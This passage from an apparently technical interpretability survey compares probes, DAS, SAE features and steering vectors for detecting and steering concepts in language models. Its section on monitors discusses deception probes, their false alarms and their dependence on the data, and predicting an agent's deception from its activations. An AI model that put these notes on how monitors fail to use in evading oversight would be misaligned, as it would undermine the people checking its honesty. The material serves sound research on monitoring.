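| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Vector trained only on outputs | 0.912 | 0.026 |

The difference of means detects concepts as well as the probe does and steers the model more than twice as well. Choosing SAE features by how well they detect a concept raised detection by 22 points without improving steering. A classifier that only counts words, with no access to the model, scored 0.914 on detection, so a high detection score is weak evidence about the model's internal computation.

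ReFT-r1 trains one direction both to detect the concept and to make the model write about it, and it steered best among the methods that add a single direction to the activations. LoReFT (Section 3), which edits activations more flexibly, scored higher, at 0.741. The vector trained only on outputs steered worst, so access to outputs was not enough by itself. AxBench does not include DAS. Its steering scores, like LoReFT's results in Section 3, are not evidence of mechanism.

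Other studies have found the same gap. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) fitted probes for ten simple topics, such as coffee and yoga, and every probe reached 100% accuracy on test data. But steering along the probes' directions required much larger changes to the activation than steering along directions taken from the model's output vocabulary. The researchers attribute this to spurious correlations in the probes' training data. They also note that probes may favour information about earlier text, whereas the vocabulary directions concern the next token.

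A direction that perfectly separates two classes can still steer the model the wrong way. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), a difference-of-means direction separated questions about real entities from questions about invented ones with an AUROC of 1.000. Adding this direction should have made the model refuse to answer questions about invented entities, but the model refused less often and fabricated more.

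*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) reports that linear regressors predicted neuron activations better than chance when the activations varied naturally, but only at chance when the researchers changed them by intervention. An intervention is a change in the data, and it breaks the natural correlations between the target and everything else.

### DAS directions as monitors

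A monitor reads activations, without changing them, to warn of problems such as deceptive answers. No 2026 study appears to have tested a DAS direction as a monitor for deception or truthfulness against a probe trained on the same pairs.

Emneby and colleagues come closest, with a comparison on people's birth years. They gave Llama-2-7B prompts that end in "was born in 19" and used the activation at the last token of the name to fit three directions. The first came from ordinary least squares, a linear regression without a penalty. The second came from ridge regression, which penalises large weights, with the strength of the penalty chosen by its effect on swaps. The third came from DAS. They scored each direction both for reading the year and for swapping it:

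| Direction | Variance in birth year left unexplained | Squared error in decade after a swap | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 7% | 13.7 | 85° |
| Ridge | 25% | 7.1 | 26° |
| DAS | 69% | 6.4 | 0° |

The squared error is 13.7 both without a swap and with a swap along the least-squares direction, so that swap does not reduce the error. DAS gives the best swap, but its direction is the worst for reading birth year. Since 69% of the variation along the DAS direction has no linear relation to birth year, a DAS swap may also transfer much other information.

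On held-out people, the unexplained share rose to 38% for least squares and stayed at 28% for ridge. The reason lies in the weight that regression gives to each principal direction of the activations:

w = c/(σ² + λ/n)

Here c is the direction's covariance with the target, σ² its variance, λ the penalty strength and n the number of examples. Without a penalty, a direction that hardly varies can get a large weight from a tiny covariance that arises by chance. The penalty keeps the denominator from becoming too small.

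Testing on held-out data does not always reveal this problem. In a small transformer trained on sequences with known hidden states, the unpenalised probe had about a tenth of the ridge probe's error on held-out sequences, yet interventions along its directions had almost no effect. Penalising low-variance directions also conflicts with whitening (Section 2), which removes a probe's preference for high-variance directions because one of them may correspond to a correlated attribute. Whether relying on low-variance directions or on a correlated attribute is the greater risk depends on the data.

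In a test on birth years, Emneby and colleagues restricted DAS to the 100 principal directions with the most weight in the least-squares probe. DAS found no direction there that changed the predicted decade, which reduces the worry that DAS can always force an output.

Deception is a much more complex target than birth year, and researchers have so far monitored it mainly with probes. These probes depend heavily on how the training data define deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained probes on pairs of honest and dishonest instructions. The choice of system prompt explained 70.6% of the variance in their performance, compared with 2.5% for the choice of factual dataset. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) found that existing deception probes often raised false alarms on harmless falsehoods, such as sarcasm, a "wrong answers only"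 game and the translation of someone else's lie.

DAS might avoid some of these errors if the model uses different directions for lying and for playing a game. But DAS might instead learn a direction that only reverses the answer, because that would satisfy the same counterfactual pairs. A useful test would be to train both methods on the same pairs, freeze the two directions, and compare their false alarms on the harmless falsehoods.

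### What each method requires

| Method | Data | Must the model perform the task? | Gradients through the model? | Main computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Inputs with labels | No | No | One run per input, then a small fit |
| Whole-state patching | Pairs with expected outputs | Yes | No | A source run and a swapped run per pair |
| DAS | Pairs with counterfactual outputs | Yes | Yes | Repeated swaps and backward passes for each site |
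| MDAS | The same, plus prompts about other attributes | Yes, for every attribute | Yes | As for DAS, with more pairs |
| SAE | Unlabelled text, then labels or swaps to choose features | Only if swaps choose the features | Only if a mask is trained on swaps | One large training run per layer |

Labels are often easier to obtain than counterfactual outputs. A person can label a review as positive, but the review has no single correct continuation after a sentiment swap. In AxBench, each synthetic example cost less than $0.00006, so 144 examples cost under a cent. A probe can also test for a property that the model never states, whereas DAS needs an output that the swap should change.

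DAS has an advantage when mistakes are rare. A correctness probe needs examples of wrong answers, but counterfactual simulation and value probing can learn from correct ones alone. But counterfactual simulation takes a lot of computation to use, because comparing each test prompt with K others requires K extra runs. A probe can reuse activations from the run that produces the answer.

The difference in compute between probing and intervening grows when many sites are searched. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) describes a sweep of probes as taking little compute and a sweep of interventions as taking a lot, but also shows why a sweep of probes can mislead. Probes were informative at the chosen layers of two multimodal models, Chameleon-7B and BAGEL. Intervening on a single direction worked in Chameleon-7B, but in BAGEL intervening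 on either one direction or 16 had no selective effect.

### Choosing by purpose

A monitor does not need to steer the model, so a correlational probe is enough if its correlation also holds where the monitor will operate. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) predicts an agent's later deception from activations recorded before its decision, and this warning is useful even if the probe's direction plays no part in the decision. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), truth probes trained on simple statements generalised to logical combinations of statements and to short question answering, although the study did not test whether the model uses those directions.

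A monitor has to be tested on data that resemble its real use. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recommends varying the output symbol independently of the correct answer, so that a truth probe cannot succeed by detecting which symbol the model is about to print. Monitors for rare events also have to be tested on data where those events are rare. At layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, the AxBench probe's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.91 on balanced data to 0.68 when about 1% of the examples were positive.

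High detection accuracy doesn't guarantee that an edit will work, so the researcher has to make the edit and check both the intended output and the attributes that should stay the same, as RAVEL does. If the aim is only to change what the model writes, prompting may be enough, because it had the best steering score in AxBench and outperformed the internal methods that Bhalla and colleagues tested.

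A claim about mechanism requires an intervention and the controls from Sections 8 and 9. If steering with a feature fails, the feature may still be useful for detection, but the failure weakens the claim that the model uses it to produce the behaviour.

Researchers who cannot run a full DAS search can fit several probes with different penalties and choose among them by testing each with activation swaps, as Emneby and colleagues did for birth year. This requires counterfactual pairs but no gradients through the model. In their study, it brought the probe to within 26 degrees of the DAS direction. But if every candidate probe also picks up a correlated attribute, choosing among them cannot remove it.
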